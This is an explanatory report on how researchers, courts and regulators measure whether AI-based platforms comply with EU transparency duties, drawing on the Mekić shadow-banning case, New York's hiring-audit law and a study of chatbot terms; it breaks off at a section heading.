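# Measuring whether AI-based platforms comply with the law, and what their users are told

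## What platforms must tell their users, and who checks

Online platforms such as Instagram, YouTube, Amazon and X use automated systems to choose what each person sees, including the order of posts, the adverts and the accounts that appear in a search. Chatbots that search the web similarly choose the sources for their answers. Several European Union laws require the companies that run these services to explain to users part of how these choices are made, and to give reasons when they restrict someone. The most detailed is the Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 regulation that places its heaviest duties on the largest platforms and search engines. Researchers, auditors, regulators and courts have since tried to find out whether companies comply with it and whether people can use the information they receive.

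In October 2023, X dropped the account of Danny Mekić, a Dutch doctoral student, from its search suggestions without telling him. He had recently posted on X about his newspaper opinion piece on a planned EU law against child abuse, which he believed would enable mass surveillance. Other users then let him know that they couldn't find him, according to Leiden University's *Danny Mekić and X back in court* (2025). Users call this shadow banning, which means that a person can still read and post as before but their account is hard for others to see.

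Under Article 17 of the DSA, X owed Mekić a written explanation. He went to court to get the reason, scope and duration of the restriction, and a contact point where he could reach the company directly and quickly (Amsterdam District Court, 2024). He won, and Leerssen (2024), in *The DSA’s first shadow banning case*, believed this was the first ruling on shadow banning under Article 17. But Mekić knew to ask only because other people had noticed the restriction. A user with fewer readers might have thought a post got no response because it was dull.

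### Which services the rules cover

An AI-based platform service is an online service whose ranking, recommendation, moderation, advertising or answers come wholly or partly from automated systems. The DSA has no such category. Its duties depend on what a service does with other people's information, and duties are added as a service does more. All intermediaries, including internet access providers, have a few. Hosting services, which store what users upload, have more. Online platforms, which also spread users' content to the public, have further duties, though micro and small firms are exempt from most of the duties added at this level. The strictest duties apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, once the European Commission (the EU's executive) has designated them as "very large". There are 28 such services,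 according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*.

ChatGPT is one of the newest very large services. The European Commission designated it on 31 August 2026, together with Reddit and Roblox, and gave all three until January 2027 to meet the extra duties (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). So in December 2026 the audit requirement and the other extra duties do not yet apply to OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, but the general duties for search engines do.

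The Commission classed ChatGPT as a search engine, not a platform. Article 3(j) of the DSA defines a search engine as a service that lets people search, "in principle, all websites". In *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) recall arguing in 2023 that web access would bring ChatGPT within this definition. OpenAI has since built search fully into the product and reports 159.1 million search users in the EU, about three and a half times the designation threshold.

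This classification affects what users can expect, because the DSA articles on complaints, deceptive design, advertising labels and recommender explanations apply to "online platforms", and the Act treats search engines separately. As worded, the Act will require a yearly audit of ChatGPT's search, but it does not clearly require OpenAI to explain recommendations in its terms. It is also unclear which answers count as search, since ChatGPT can reply without consulting the web. Vermeulen and Lemoine expect many of the open questions to be answered only as the Commission's supervision proceeds.

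### What the Digital Services Act requires

Article 14 requires every intermediary to describe in its terms and conditions the restrictions it may place on users' content and the policies and tools it uses for moderation, including algorithmic decision-making and human review. The terms must be written in clear, unambiguous language and published in an easily accessible, machine-readable format. Very large services must also provide a short summary and publish their terms in the official languages of every member state where they operate.

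Article 17 takes over when a company acts against a particular person. A hosting service that removes or demotes content, stops payments, or suspends an account must send the affected user a statement of reasons. The statement has to cover:

- what the restriction is and, where relevant, how long it lasts and in which countries it applies
- the facts behind the decision
- whether automated tools found the content or took the decision
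- the law or the contract term on which the company relies
- how to contest the decision

Online platforms must also file these statements, without personal data, in the Transparency Database, a public collection that the Commission runs.

Article 17 applies only when the company restricts content because it considers the content illegal or contrary to its terms. The platform must issue a statement when it demotes a post as a sanction, but not when the post sinks because the ranking system predicts little interest in it. This makes compliance hard to check, because the two cases look much the same to the post's author and to outside researchers.

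Users who receive a statement can challenge the decision under Articles 20 and 21. Platforms must run a free electronic complaint system and keep it open to the user for at least six months after the decision. Qualified staff must supervise the outcome, so a platform may not leave it to software alone. A user who is still unhappy can go to an out-of-court settlement body that a national regulator has certified as independent and expert. The platform must engage in good faith, and it pays the body's fees if the user wins. It doesn't have to accept the result, because these bodies cannot impose a binding settlement. The user can go to court at any stage.

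Article 27 covers feeds and other recommender systems, meaning automated systems that select or order what a user sees. A platform that uses one must set out its main parameters in its terms, in plain language. It must explain which criteria matter most in determining what the system suggests, and why, and describe any options users have to change these parameters. If it offers several versions of a feed, users must be able to switch between them directly in the part of the interface where the ranking appears. Article 38 also requires very large services to offer at least one version of each recommender system that does not use profiling, meaning automated analysis of personal data to predict someone's interests or behaviour. The usual example is a reverse-chronological feed from accounts the user follows.

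Article 25 bans interfaces that deceive or manipulate users or seriously impair their ability to choose freely. This ban can be important in applying Article 38. Amsterdam judges held that Meta's practice of returning people to the profiled feed after they had switched away was a prohibited "dark pattern", according to Digital Watch's *Dutch court increases pressure on Meta over non-profiling social media feeds*. Article 25 does not apply to practices already covered by EU data protection law or the directive on unfair commercial practices, so a misleading cookie banner, for instance, is normally a matter for the data protection authorities.

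Article 26 requires platforms to show, on each advert and in real time, that it is an advert, on whose behalf it appears, who paid for it if that is someone else, and the main parameters used to select the viewer. Article 39 requires very large services to keep a searchable public repository of the adverts they have carried, from the first showing until a year after the last. Each entry must give the advertiser, the period the advert ran, the targeting criteria and the number of people reached.

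Two further articles give outsiders information that users cannot get on their own. Under Article 37, very large services must pay for a yearly independent audit of their compliance with the Act's due diligence duties and publish the report. Under Article 40, regulators can obtain these services' data and demand an explanation of how their algorithms work. Researchers vetted by a national regulator can obtain internal data to study systemic risks in the EU, such as threats to elections or to users' health, and a wider group of researchers can collect data that is already public.

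### Duties in other laws, and what changed in 2026

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to the same systems when they process personal data. Articles 13 and 14 require a company to tell people what it does with their data, whether it collected the data from them or from elsewhere. Article 15 lets anyone ask for a copy of the data a company holds on them. All three articles require the company to disclose solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, and to give "meaningful information about the logic involved". Article 22 allows such decisions only if a contract, a law or explicit consent justifies them. A company that relies on a contract or consent must let people contest the outcome and obtain human review.

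Much depends on what counts as "significant". The order of an ordinary feed probably doesn't, but a seller's loss of an account may well. Shadow banning is somewhere in between. *District Court of Amsterdam rules that X has violated the DSA* (Golunova, 2024) reports that in Mekić's case the Amsterdam court found a breach of the GDPR as well as the DSA.

For businesses that reach consumers through platforms, Article 5 of the EU's 2019 Platform-to-Business Regulation requires platforms to state in their terms the main parameters that determine ranking and why some weigh more than others. Search engines must publish a similar description. If payment can improve a position, the company must explain how, but it does not have to reveal its algorithm. Because the regulation and the DSA define search engines in nearly the same words, Article 5 may partly fill the gap that the DSA's Article 27 leaves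 for ChatGPT.

The Digital Omnibus, a package that the Commission proposed in November 2025 to simplify EU digital law, would repeal the whole P2B Regulation, as the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal* sets out. Göhsl (2026), in *The EU May Repeal P2B Regulation as Part of Its Digital Omnibus*, noted that the Digital Markets Act, which regulates the most powerful platforms, relies on this regulation to define search engines. National governments seem to prefer a partial repeal. A leaked draft from June 2026, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), would keep the duty in Article 5 but remove one way to enforce it by deleting Article 14, which lets trade associations sue on behalf of businesses.

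None of this is law yet. The governments agreed their negotiating position in October 2026, but talks could not start until the Parliament had agreed its own (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, 22 October). The package would also amend the GDPR, but as of December 2026 both the GDPR and the ranking rule still apply in their existing form.

Article 50 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system such as a chatbot, unless that is obvious. Providers must mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a form that machines can detect, and those who publish deepfakes must disclose them. A July 2026 amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and beyond. Article 50 still took effect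 on 2 August 2026, as the law firm Goodwin pointed out in its alert *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), though many people thought it had been postponed too. Only the marking duty had a grace period, for generative systems already on the market by that date, and it ended on 2 December, so all of Article 50 now applies.

A company can comply with Article 50 by telling people that they are talking to a machine, without explaining why the machine gave one answer and not another. Any requirement to explain that has to come from the DSA, the ranking rule or the GDPR.

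### Who enforces the duties

| Duty | Who enforces it | Highest fine |
|---|---|---|
| DSA Articles 14, 17, 20, 21, 25, 26, 27 | The regulator in the country of the company's main EU establishment; for very large services, the Commission too | 6% of worldwide annual turnover |
| DSA Articles 37 to 40 | The Commission | 6% of worldwide annual turnover |
| GDPR Articles 13 to 15 and 22 | National data protection authorities | €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
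| Platform-to-Business Regulation, Article 5 | Bodies that each member state chooses | Set by national law |
| AI Act, Article 50 | National authorities; for AI built into very large services, and for many systems built on general-purpose models, the Commission's AI Office | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

Many of the large companies run their EU business from Ireland, so Irish authorities do much of this work. A Dutch user can complain to the Dutch regulator, which passes the complaint on. When the Commission itself acts against a very large service, it requests information, opens a formal investigation, issues preliminary findings and then makes a final decision. Peers (2026) explains in *Digital Services Act* that a company can avoid a fine by agreeing to binding commitments before the final decision, and that a company that ignores the decision can face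 further penalties for each day of delay.

Individuals can also go to court themselves, and the DSA gives users a right to seek compensation for damage caused by a breach. Peers notes, however, that the case law has not yet clarified whether individuals can enforce the Act in court alongside the regulators. The Amsterdam judges readily accepted Mekić's claim, but a district court's view does not bind courts in other countries, so a similar claim could be decided differently elsewhere until the EU's Court of Justice rules.

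### Four roles one person can hold

Which of these rights a person has depends on the capacity in which that person acts, and Mekić held several at once.

He was a data subject, because X processed information that identified him. This is the widest of the roles, since even someone who has never joined a platform can be a data subject. Data subjects have rights under the GDPR, including the right to request the data a company holds on them, but they can't use these rights to see how the platform treats anyone else.

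He was arguably a consumer too, since he paid for an X Premium subscription. EU law defines a consumer as a person acting outside their trade or profession, and protects consumers against unfair contract terms and misleading practices. It also entitles consumers searching for products on a marketplace to know the main parameters that determine the ranking.

He was taking part in an argument about a bill as a citizen, but no article of the DSA gives rights to citizens as such. The right to a statement of reasons belongs to any "recipient of the service", which means anyone who uses it, whatever their nationality. The DSA serves people as citizens through information about the platform as a whole, namely the advertising repository, the published audits, the platforms' periodic reports on moderation and the studies researchers produce with the data they obtain. A reader with no account can use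 the repository to see who paid for a campaign.

The remaining role is business user. If Mekić had sold courses to consumers through an online marketplace, the Platform-to-Business Regulation would have entitled him to read there why his offers ranked where they did, and to receive reasons if the marketplace suspended him.

### From existence to use

A right to information can fail at several points in the five steps between the company and the person. Any test of compliance examines at least one of these steps.

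1. The information must exist. X sent Mekić no statement of reasons, so his case failed at this point and nothing further along could help him.
2. The person must be able to find it. Several articles address this directly, as when Article 27 requires the feed switch to sit next to the feed. A correct explanation in the fortieth paragraph of a help page exists and might as well not.
3. It must be true. A platform could publish a tidy list of ranking criteria that omits the one with the most weight. Of the DSA articles described above, only Article 39 expressly calls for accurate and complete information, and even there the company need only make "reasonable efforts". Elsewhere the drafters took truth for granted, although a false explanation can hardly count as an explanation. This is also the step that outsiders find hardest to check, because the evidence sits inside the company.
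4. The person must understand it. The laws require "plain" or "intelligible" language, which is a property of the text. Whether an actual reader understood it is a separate fact, and finding out means asking readers.
5. The person must be able to use it to exercise a right: to contest a removal while the complaint window is open, or to choose a feed that stays chosen. Meta's users had a non-profiled feed and could find it, but the app kept undoing their choice.

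Lawyers and auditors often separate formal compliance, where the required document, notice or control exists, from substantive compliance, where it achieves the rule's purpose. Formal compliance covers only the first step, or perhaps the first two. The later steps belong to substantive compliance, and they do not always follow from one another. A person can understand an explanation and still be misinformed because the explanation was false. Another can press the appeal button and win a complaint without having understood the notice. A good result at one step is therefore weak evidence of a good result at the others, so each has to be measured separately.

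## Turning a legal duty into something that can be measured

Article 27 of the DSA requires platforms to explain their recommender systems in "plain and intelligible language". Before anyone can check compliance, someone has to decide what makes a sentence plain, who has to understand it, and how many of them have to. Researchers call this operationalisation, which means turning a legal phrase into a test that different observers can apply in the same way.

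### From a phrase to a score

The same article requires the control for switching between feeds to be "directly and easily accessible". The text of the Act published by the Council of the EU defines neither "directly accessible" nor "easily accessible". A research team therefore has to break the rule into elements, find observable signs of each one, and decide how to score them and what score is good enough. The table shows one way to do this, though another team could reasonably choose differently.

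| Step | "Plain and intelligible language" | "Directly and easily accessible" |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | Article 27(1): the platform explains its main parameters in its terms | Article 27(3): the user can switch between versions of the feed |
| Elements | Plain: ordinary words, definite statements. Intelligible: a typical user can work out why a post appeared | Directly: the control is in the feed or next to it. Easily: a user who wants it finds it quickly |
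| Observable signs | Undefined technical terms; hedges such as "may"; users' answers to questions about the text | Taps needed from the feed; wording of the label; whether testers find the control |
| Scoring | Two coders mark every sentence on the parameters; 50 users answer four questions each | Two coders count taps on the phone app and the website; 50 testers get one minute each |
| Threshold | No hedges or undefined terms; 40 of the 50 users get three answers right | No more than two taps; 40 of the 50 testers succeed |

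Several of these signs come from data protection law, which uses similar words. The Article 29 Working Party, a since-replaced body of national data protection authorities, wrote guidelines on transparency under the GDPR. They treat "intelligible and easily accessible" and "clear and plain language" as separate requirements, which is a good reason to score them separately. According to LexBlog, the guidelines treat information as intelligible if an average member of the intended audience can understand it, and they suggest that companies test this on panels of users. Under the guidelines, privacy information in an app should never be more than "two taps away". MediaPost highlighted the advice to avoid qualifiers such as "may", "might", "some" and "often". A platform could fairly object that these guidelines concern privacy notices and do not bind it under the DSA, but a team is still in a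 stronger position using a published standard than relying on its own taste.

The threshold is the weakest part of the measure, because Article 27 doesn't mention two taps or 40 users out of 50. If the team publishes only "pass" or "fail", readers can't see how much the result depends on that choice. The team should also publish the tap counts and the share of testers who succeeded, so that someone who thinks three taps are acceptable can recalculate the result.

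Two rulings of the EU's Court of Justice show why a readability formula, which scores words and sentences by their length, isn't enough without a user panel. In one, a Lithuanian client challenged a lawyer's bill for €9,900 in fees, based on a contract that set an hourly rate and little else. That clause would score very well on a readability formula, but the Court held that it was not in "plain intelligible language" because the client couldn't use it to evaluate what the contract would cost her, as the Law Gazette reported. The Court had taken the same position in 2014 in *Kásler*, a case about a loan in a foreign currency. That judgment, which Housing Rights Watch (2014) reproduces, requires the term to be grammatically intelligible and the contract to set out transparently how the mechanism the term refers to works.

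Both rulings interpret the EU's directive on unfair contract terms, so a court could read Article 27 more loosely. But the DSA also supports the stricter reading. Under recital 70, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, platforms should ensure that users "understand how information is prioritised for them".

A team that scores only how plainly an explanation is worded can also give a company a better mark for telling users less. A feed may weigh hundreds of signals against each other, and a company can always make its explanation plainer by leaving something out. In *Plain, Clear, and Something More?*, Roebuck (2014) argued that plain language cannot carry every meaning and that the true criterion is clarity.

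### Where careful coders disagree

Suppose a platform's terms contain this sentence: "We may use signals such as your activity to suggest posts that might interest you." One coder passes it because its words are short and its grammar is simple. Another fails it because it contains two hedges and doesn't tell users whether watching a video to the end counts for more than liking it. Both are honest readings of the phrase, but the Court's rulings support the stricter one. The team can write that reading into its codebook (the coders' instructions) by requiring each sentence to name the behaviour that counts.

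A better codebook won't resolve other disagreements. The law firm Freshfields reads Article 27 as not requiring platforms to disclose every parameter, which seems right. So if a platform lists four criteria, one coder may accept the list while another wants to know whether an unlisted fifth carries more weight. They can't settle this from the text, so the right score is "cannot tell". If the scoring sheet lacks that option, the coders have to guess.

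Tap counts also depend on who does the test, though they look more objective. If the switch is behind a small icon without a label, a coder who knows the icon records one tap, while half the testers never find it. Article 27(3) settles where to start counting, since it refers to the section where the ranking appears, but it doesn't specify whether scrolling counts or whether the phone app and the website need separate scores.

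A team should therefore have two people code the same material independently and report how often they agree. The raw percentage can flatter them. Suppose two coders each fail 10 notices out of 100, and their verdicts match on 84. That sounds respectable. But coders who failed 10 notices each entirely at random would match on about 82, because most of the time both would say "pass". Cohen's kappa, a common measure, corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible:

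$$\kappa = \frac{0.84 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} \approx 0.11$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Of the 18 notices in this example that at least one coder failed, both failed only 2. Any breach rate the team published from this coding would depend mostly on who the coders were. Trained coders have also disagreed over the terms of generative AI services, and the DSA's independent auditors have defined the same legal phrases differently.

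### Documents, effects and verdicts

Rorie and van Rooij (2022), in *Measuring compliance*, describe compliance as the behavioural response to legal rules and regard measuring it as a fundamental challenge that scholars have yet to solve. On this definition, a published document is at most one part of compliance, but it gets most of the attention because it is the easiest part to count. The host of the Human Risk Podcast (2022), introducing an interview with the two editors, made the same complaint about companies that count hours of staff training, since the count doesn't show that the training reduced any risk.

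The American sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how employers responded to US civil rights law. The law was vague about what they had to do, so they created visible structures such as anti-discrimination policies, grievance procedures and equal opportunity offices. Some of these worked and others were mostly symbolic. Judges then came to treat the existence of the structures as evidence of compliance, so employers in effect helped define the standard they had to meet. Researchers who score platforms by checking whether documents exist risk making the same mistake as the judges.

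A notice can comply with the law formally but not in substance. In a statement of reasons under Article 17, a platform might fill in every field: visibility restricted, automated detection used, breach of the community guidelines, appeal possible. The statement would pass a formal check, but Article 17(4) also requires information that reasonably allows the user to "effectively exercise" the options for redress. To test that, a team could give the notice and the post to a group of users and ask each to write an appeal. If most of them argue against an accusation the platform never made, because they can't tell which guideline it applied, the notice fails in substance.

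Formal checks are still worth doing. They take so little work that a small team can run them on every platform, and coders rarely disagree about the results. A failure is also much more informative than a pass. If a platform has published no explanation, researchers don't need to test whether users understand one.

A court ruling or a regulator's decision differs from a coder's judgment. The Amsterdam court found that X had breached its duty to explain itself to Mekić. That finding is better evidence about his case than any coder could produce, because the judges heard both sides and had the authority to apply the law. But it can't be used to estimate how often X fails to send such explanations, because Mekić was not a randomly chosen user.

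The outcome of a case also depends on more than what the company did. A claimant can lose because the evidence was too weak or because the rule didn't cover the service. A regulator can close an investigation by accepting commitments from the company without deciding whether it broke the law. Regulators' files are also incomplete, because inspectors record problems only where they look. According to a note on the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2021), Rorie and van Rooij's book has a chapter on inspection data and another on ethnography, in which researchers watch how people inside a firm deal with rules from day to day.

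A coder's "fail" does not legally establish a breach, and the company has had no chance to answer it. Legal verdicts and measurements are most useful together. A team can check its test against notices that a court has already judged, and a regulator can use a survey to choose which companies to investigate.

### The missing denominator

To state a compliance rate, researchers need to know how many companies the duty covers and how many have met it. They could not establish both numbers for a New York City law on hiring software.

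New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* regulates automated tools that employers use to screen job applicants or choose staff for promotion. An employer that uses one must commission an independent audit every year, post a summary of the results on its website and notify candidates. The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023. *Null Compliance*, by Wright, Muenster and colleagues, examines how employers responded.

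After being trained to behave like job seekers, 155 Cornell University students looked for audit reports and notices from 391 employers. Each student had up to 30 minutes per employer to search its website and its pages on two job sites. The employers were randomly selected from a list made up mainly of firms that had hired Cornell graduates. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. At the time, 267 of the employers were advertising jobs in New York City, and these accounted for 14 of the reports and 12 of the notices.

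The researchers found audit reports for 14 of the 267 employers, about 5%. They did not conclude that the other 95% were breaking the law, because employers themselves decide whether the law covers them. Under the city's rules, a tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including those of human staff. Two employers could use identical software and only one would need an audit, depending on how each describes its hiring process. With 14 reports, the compliance rate would be 70% if 20 of the employers used a covered tool, but 7% if 200 did.

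Even this sum assumes that all 14 were covered. Employers sometimes comply when they don't have to, out of caution or concern for their reputation. One employer in the study published an audit with a long disclaimer that its tool was not covered.

Wright and colleagues call this situation null compliance, and they stress that the term describes what the public knows about an employer, not its conduct. They list seven possible reasons for a missing report. The employer may use no such tool, may never have heard of the law, or may have decided that its tool is exempt. It may still be looking for an auditor, or it may have done the audit and kept it private to reduce its legal risk. It may have notified candidates by email or post, which the law allows, or published the documents where hardly anyone would find them. Some of these are breaches and others are lawful, but a student searching online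 cannot tell which applies.

The team also wrote to the employers, and 26 replied. Twenty-three said the law did not apply to them, and two sent audit reports that the students had missed. One said it had complied by no longer using such tools for jobs in New York City, though it still uses them elsewhere. An outsider would have recorded this as another missing report.

The DSA has versions of this problem too. Only the platform knows whether it demoted a post as a sanction, and so whether it owed a statement of reasons. It owes no statement if it has no contact details for the user, or if the content was "deceptive high-volume commercial content", which the platform itself decides. So when a user receives no statement, an outsider usually can't tell whether one was due. Other duties apply to a known set of services. The Commission publishes the list of very large services, so anyone can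 count how many have published a yearly audit.

A regulator with legal powers should be able to get past null compliance, but New York's agency, the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, mostly waited for complaints. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published an audit of the agency's work (report 2024-N-6). DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the audit's main results. The Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached the agency. The agency had checked 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same set and found at least 17 potential problems.

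Two groups of officials applied the same law to the same documents, and their counts of potential violations differed by a factor of 17. The law firm reports that the agency had not used its own formal workbook for such checks or the technical experts available to it at another city office. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, reports that the potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how companies posted the results.

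The 17 potential violations don't show that 17 of the 32 companies broke the law, because one company can account for several violations and the agency declined to investigate them all fully. The 32 were not a random sample either. They came from publications by Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union, which had listed companies with published audits. Every one had therefore made some effort to comply, and the check left out employers that had not published an audit.

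The agency told the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. That is weak reassurance, given how it was looking for violations. The hotline sent one test caller to the employer the caller was complaining about, and Timko and Schmidt report that most of the test calls were never recorded as complaints about hiring tools. The agency accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations but declined to research why it received so few complaints. According to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), by November 2026 the agency had more money and staff and a new research and analytics division, and its priorities included automated decisions.

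### Correcting for the test's own mistakes

Even when researchers know exactly which notices a rule covers, their test will misjudge some of them. The test's sensitivity is the share of faulty notices it flags, and its specificity is the share of sound notices it passes. Researchers can estimate both by running the test on notices whose status they already know, such as those a panel of lawyers has judged.

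The flags come from two groups: faulty notices that the test catches, and sound notices that it flags by mistake.

$$\text{flagged rate} = \text{true rate} \times \text{sensitivity} + (1 - \text{true rate}) \times (1 - \text{specificity})$$

Solving for the true rate gives a correction that epidemiologists use for imperfect medical tests:

$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{flagged rate} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

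If a good test, with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, flags 60 of 1,000 notices, or 6%, the true rate is (0.06 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.01 / 0.85, or about 1.2%. If it flags 200, the true rate is 0.15 / 0.85, or about 17.6%.

| Out of 1,000 notices | 60 flagged | 200 flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty and flagged | 11 | 159 |
| Sound but flagged (false alarms) | 49 | 41 |
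| Faulty but missed | 1 | 18 |
| Estimated true rate | 1.2% | 17.6% |

In the 60-flag case, a researcher who published "6% of notices break the rules" would overstate the problem fivefold, and a platform that checked each flag would show that most were wrong. The test's error rates are the same in both columns, but when nearly all notices are sound, even a small error rate among them produces more flags than the few faulty notices do.

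The correction depends on an accurate figure for specificity. If the true specificity is 0.94 instead of 0.95, the 6% result becomes a breach rate of zero, and if it is 0.96, the breach rate is 2.3%. To know specificity to within one percentage point, a team would need to run the test on about 1,800 notices known to be sound, which is more than the survey itself covers. With 200 flags, the same uncertainty matters much less, since the estimate only moves between 16.7% and 18.6%. A cheap test can therefore show that a platform has a serious problem, but it can't distinguish a platform with few breaches from one with none.

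When faults are rare, having a person check every flag removes the false alarms. Wright and colleagues told their students to record anything that might be relevant, then checked the records. Only 31% of those the students thought might be audit reports were audit reports, and the researchers discarded the rest. Checking flags can't recover what the search missed, but two reports that employers sent in later showed that the search had missed some.

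The formula can't usefully correct a test that misses nearly all violations. If all 17 of the Comptroller's potential violations were real, and the agency's single finding was among them, the agency's sensitivity was about 0.06. Even with no false alarms, the formula would divide by that number, which would multiply any error in the agency's count by 17.

Finding no faults also needs interpreting. If the true breach rate is *p*, the chance that *n* random checks find nothing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 clean checks, a researcher can say with 95% confidence only that the breach rate is below about 1%. For a platform that sends a million notices a year, a 1% breach rate would mean 10,000 faulty notices. The 1% limit holds only if the checks detect every fault in the sample. If they detect half, the limit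 rises to about 2%.

### Languages, countries and time

The rule of three assumes independent random checks, but notices from a platform are seldom independent because a company sends the same template thousands of times. If 300 notices come from ten templates, and notices from the same template always pass or fail together, the researcher has made only ten independent checks. Finding no breaches is then consistent with a breach rate as high as about 26%. A good sample includes a range of templates, types of restriction and kinds of user.

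The sample should also cover different languages. The EU has 24 official languages, so the 28 very large services could have 672 versions of their terms between them, and researchers tend to read the English ones. If a team drew 1,000 notices in proportion to population, it would expect about one from Malta, which is too few to judge whether Maltese users get decent explanations. It could instead draw, say, 100 notices in each language, report each language separately, and weight the results by number of users to get a figure for the whole EU.

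Some signs also don't carry over from one language to another. Taps can be counted the same way in any language, but readability formulas depend on a language's typical word length, and a list of English hedges is of no use in Finnish. The user panel has to be local too.

The rule itself can differ between language versions. In May 2023 the Polish digital rights organisation Panoptykon (2023) found that the official Polish translation of Article 27 limited it to very large platforms, although the final version covers smaller ones too. EU law treats every language version as equally authentic. A careful coder using the Polish text could therefore have marked a medium-sized platform "not covered" while an equally careful colleague using the English text marked it "fail".

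Platforms also change over time. They rewrite their terms and rearrange their apps, and they often show different designs to different users at the same time. Each result therefore needs a date, a country, a language, the version of the app, and a saved copy of what the coder saw, so that others can check the score later. Archiving can be difficult. Metaxa and co-authors (2025) collected all 116 public audits under the New York law that they knew of up to early November 2024, and described extensive difficulties in finding and archiving them.

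The pass rate may rise from one year to the next because the platforms improved, because the coders grew more lenient, or because the team added smaller platforms to its list. To tell these causes apart, researchers can follow the same services each year and have this year's coders rescore some of last year's saved copies without knowing their date. If they pass copies that last year's coders failed, the coding has become more lenient.

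### When companies learn the test

The main figure in audits under New York's Local Law 144 is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group. The law sets no limit, but a rule of thumb in US employment practice is that a ratio below 0.8 deserves a closer look. Wright and colleagues found 386 ratios in published reports, and only nine were below 0.8. They speculated that employers with good results may be more willing to publish them, or that the figures may be wrong. They doubted that so few employers used tools with worse results.

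The researchers used examples from other fields to show how companies can look better on a measure without behaving better. A firm can avoid finding out whether it has a problem. A New York employer's penalties under the law could in theory reach at most $547,500 a year, while a discrimination case could cost much more, so an employer may prefer to have no audit that a claimant could quote. A firm can also publish selectively, comply in a place where few people will look, or report false figures, as researchers have caught both polluters and their hired auditors doing with air quality data.

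Platforms could do much the same with the test in the table above. A company that knows about the two-tap threshold can put the switch two taps away under a label that nobody understands. If coders penalise the word "may", its lawyers can write "we show you posts you will enjoy", which contains no hedge and explains nothing. If they know the four questions for the user panel, they can answer those and leave everything else vague.

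Keeping the whole test secret would be unfair, since companies are entitled to know what the law expects of them. Researchers can publish the rule, its elements and the scoring method, and hold back the questions, the sample and the date. They can also write new questions each year while keeping some of the old ones. If users do better on the old questions but not on the new ones, the company has probably learned the test rather than made its explanations clearer.

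## Reading the terms, policies and ranking explanations

Outsiders can check a company's published documents without an account, a court order or an insider, and the company can hardly dispute what is on its own website. But two people often interpret the same contract differently, so researchers use document analysis to get a reading that others can reproduce. They choose the services, decide which texts to include and save copies. They then write a codebook of questions, have two people answer them separately, and settle the disagreements before comparing the answers with the legal rule.

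*Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) examines the contracts that people in the EU accept when they use a generative AI service. It covers two services from established technology companies (Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot), two from outside the US (DeepSeek, from China, and Mistral's Le Chat, from France) and two from prominent newer companies (OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude).

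### Which texts count

The team started from the links in each service's web interface and added other documents only if the company had made them part of the terms. This gave them 21 documents, from one for Le Chat to seven for ChatGPT. They coded copies archived on 6 November 2025.

A rule like this can change the findings. It excluded Google's privacy policy, so the team entered "not applicable" for Google in a table on whether companies train their models on users' chats. Earlier research had found both the training clause and the opt-out in that policy. Someone who read only the table could conclude that Google doesn't train its models on users' chats.

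The texts were sometimes hard to find, which is itself a result. The terms link in Copilot led to a marketing page on every device and browser the team tried. None of the pages Copilot linked to led to the "Copilot Terms of Use", which the team eventually found through a web search.

### Two readers, 59 questions

The codebook had 59 questions, most with a fixed list of possible answers and a sample sentence to look for. Pandit and colleagues told coders to record only what the text stated. For example, a warning that the model may invent things did not count as a measure of service quality unless the company stated how often this happens.

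Four coders worked in pairs, with a different pair for each service. In 57 cases one coder recorded something that the other did not, and in 29 the two recorded conflicting answers.

| Service | Documents | Only one coder found it | Coders conflicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Claude | 3 | 10 | 4 |
| Copilot | 5 | 15 | 9 |
| DeepSeek | 3 | 15 | 8 |
| Gemini | 2 | 11 | 4 |
| Le Chat | 1 | 2 | 0 |

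The columns add up to 58 and 28, so the team seems to have put one case in the wrong group, but the total is 86 either way. If each case is one question about one service, the coders disagreed on about a quarter of the 354 answers. That is a lot for a codebook designed to leave out interpretation. Most of the disagreements arose because one coder overlooked a clause or recorded an irrelevant one. With a single coder, many of these errors would have ended up in the published findings.

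The table can't show whether Copilot's and DeepSeek's terms are the most confusing, because each service had its own pair of coders, and a pair may disagree either because the contract is confusing or because the coders are mismatched. One coder with experience of legal terms then settled all 86 disagreements together with the pairs. Four people can form only six pairs, so each coder belonged to three of them. The adjudicator was therefore apparently a party to the disagreement for half the services, and an outside adjudicator would have been better.

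### What the six contracts contain

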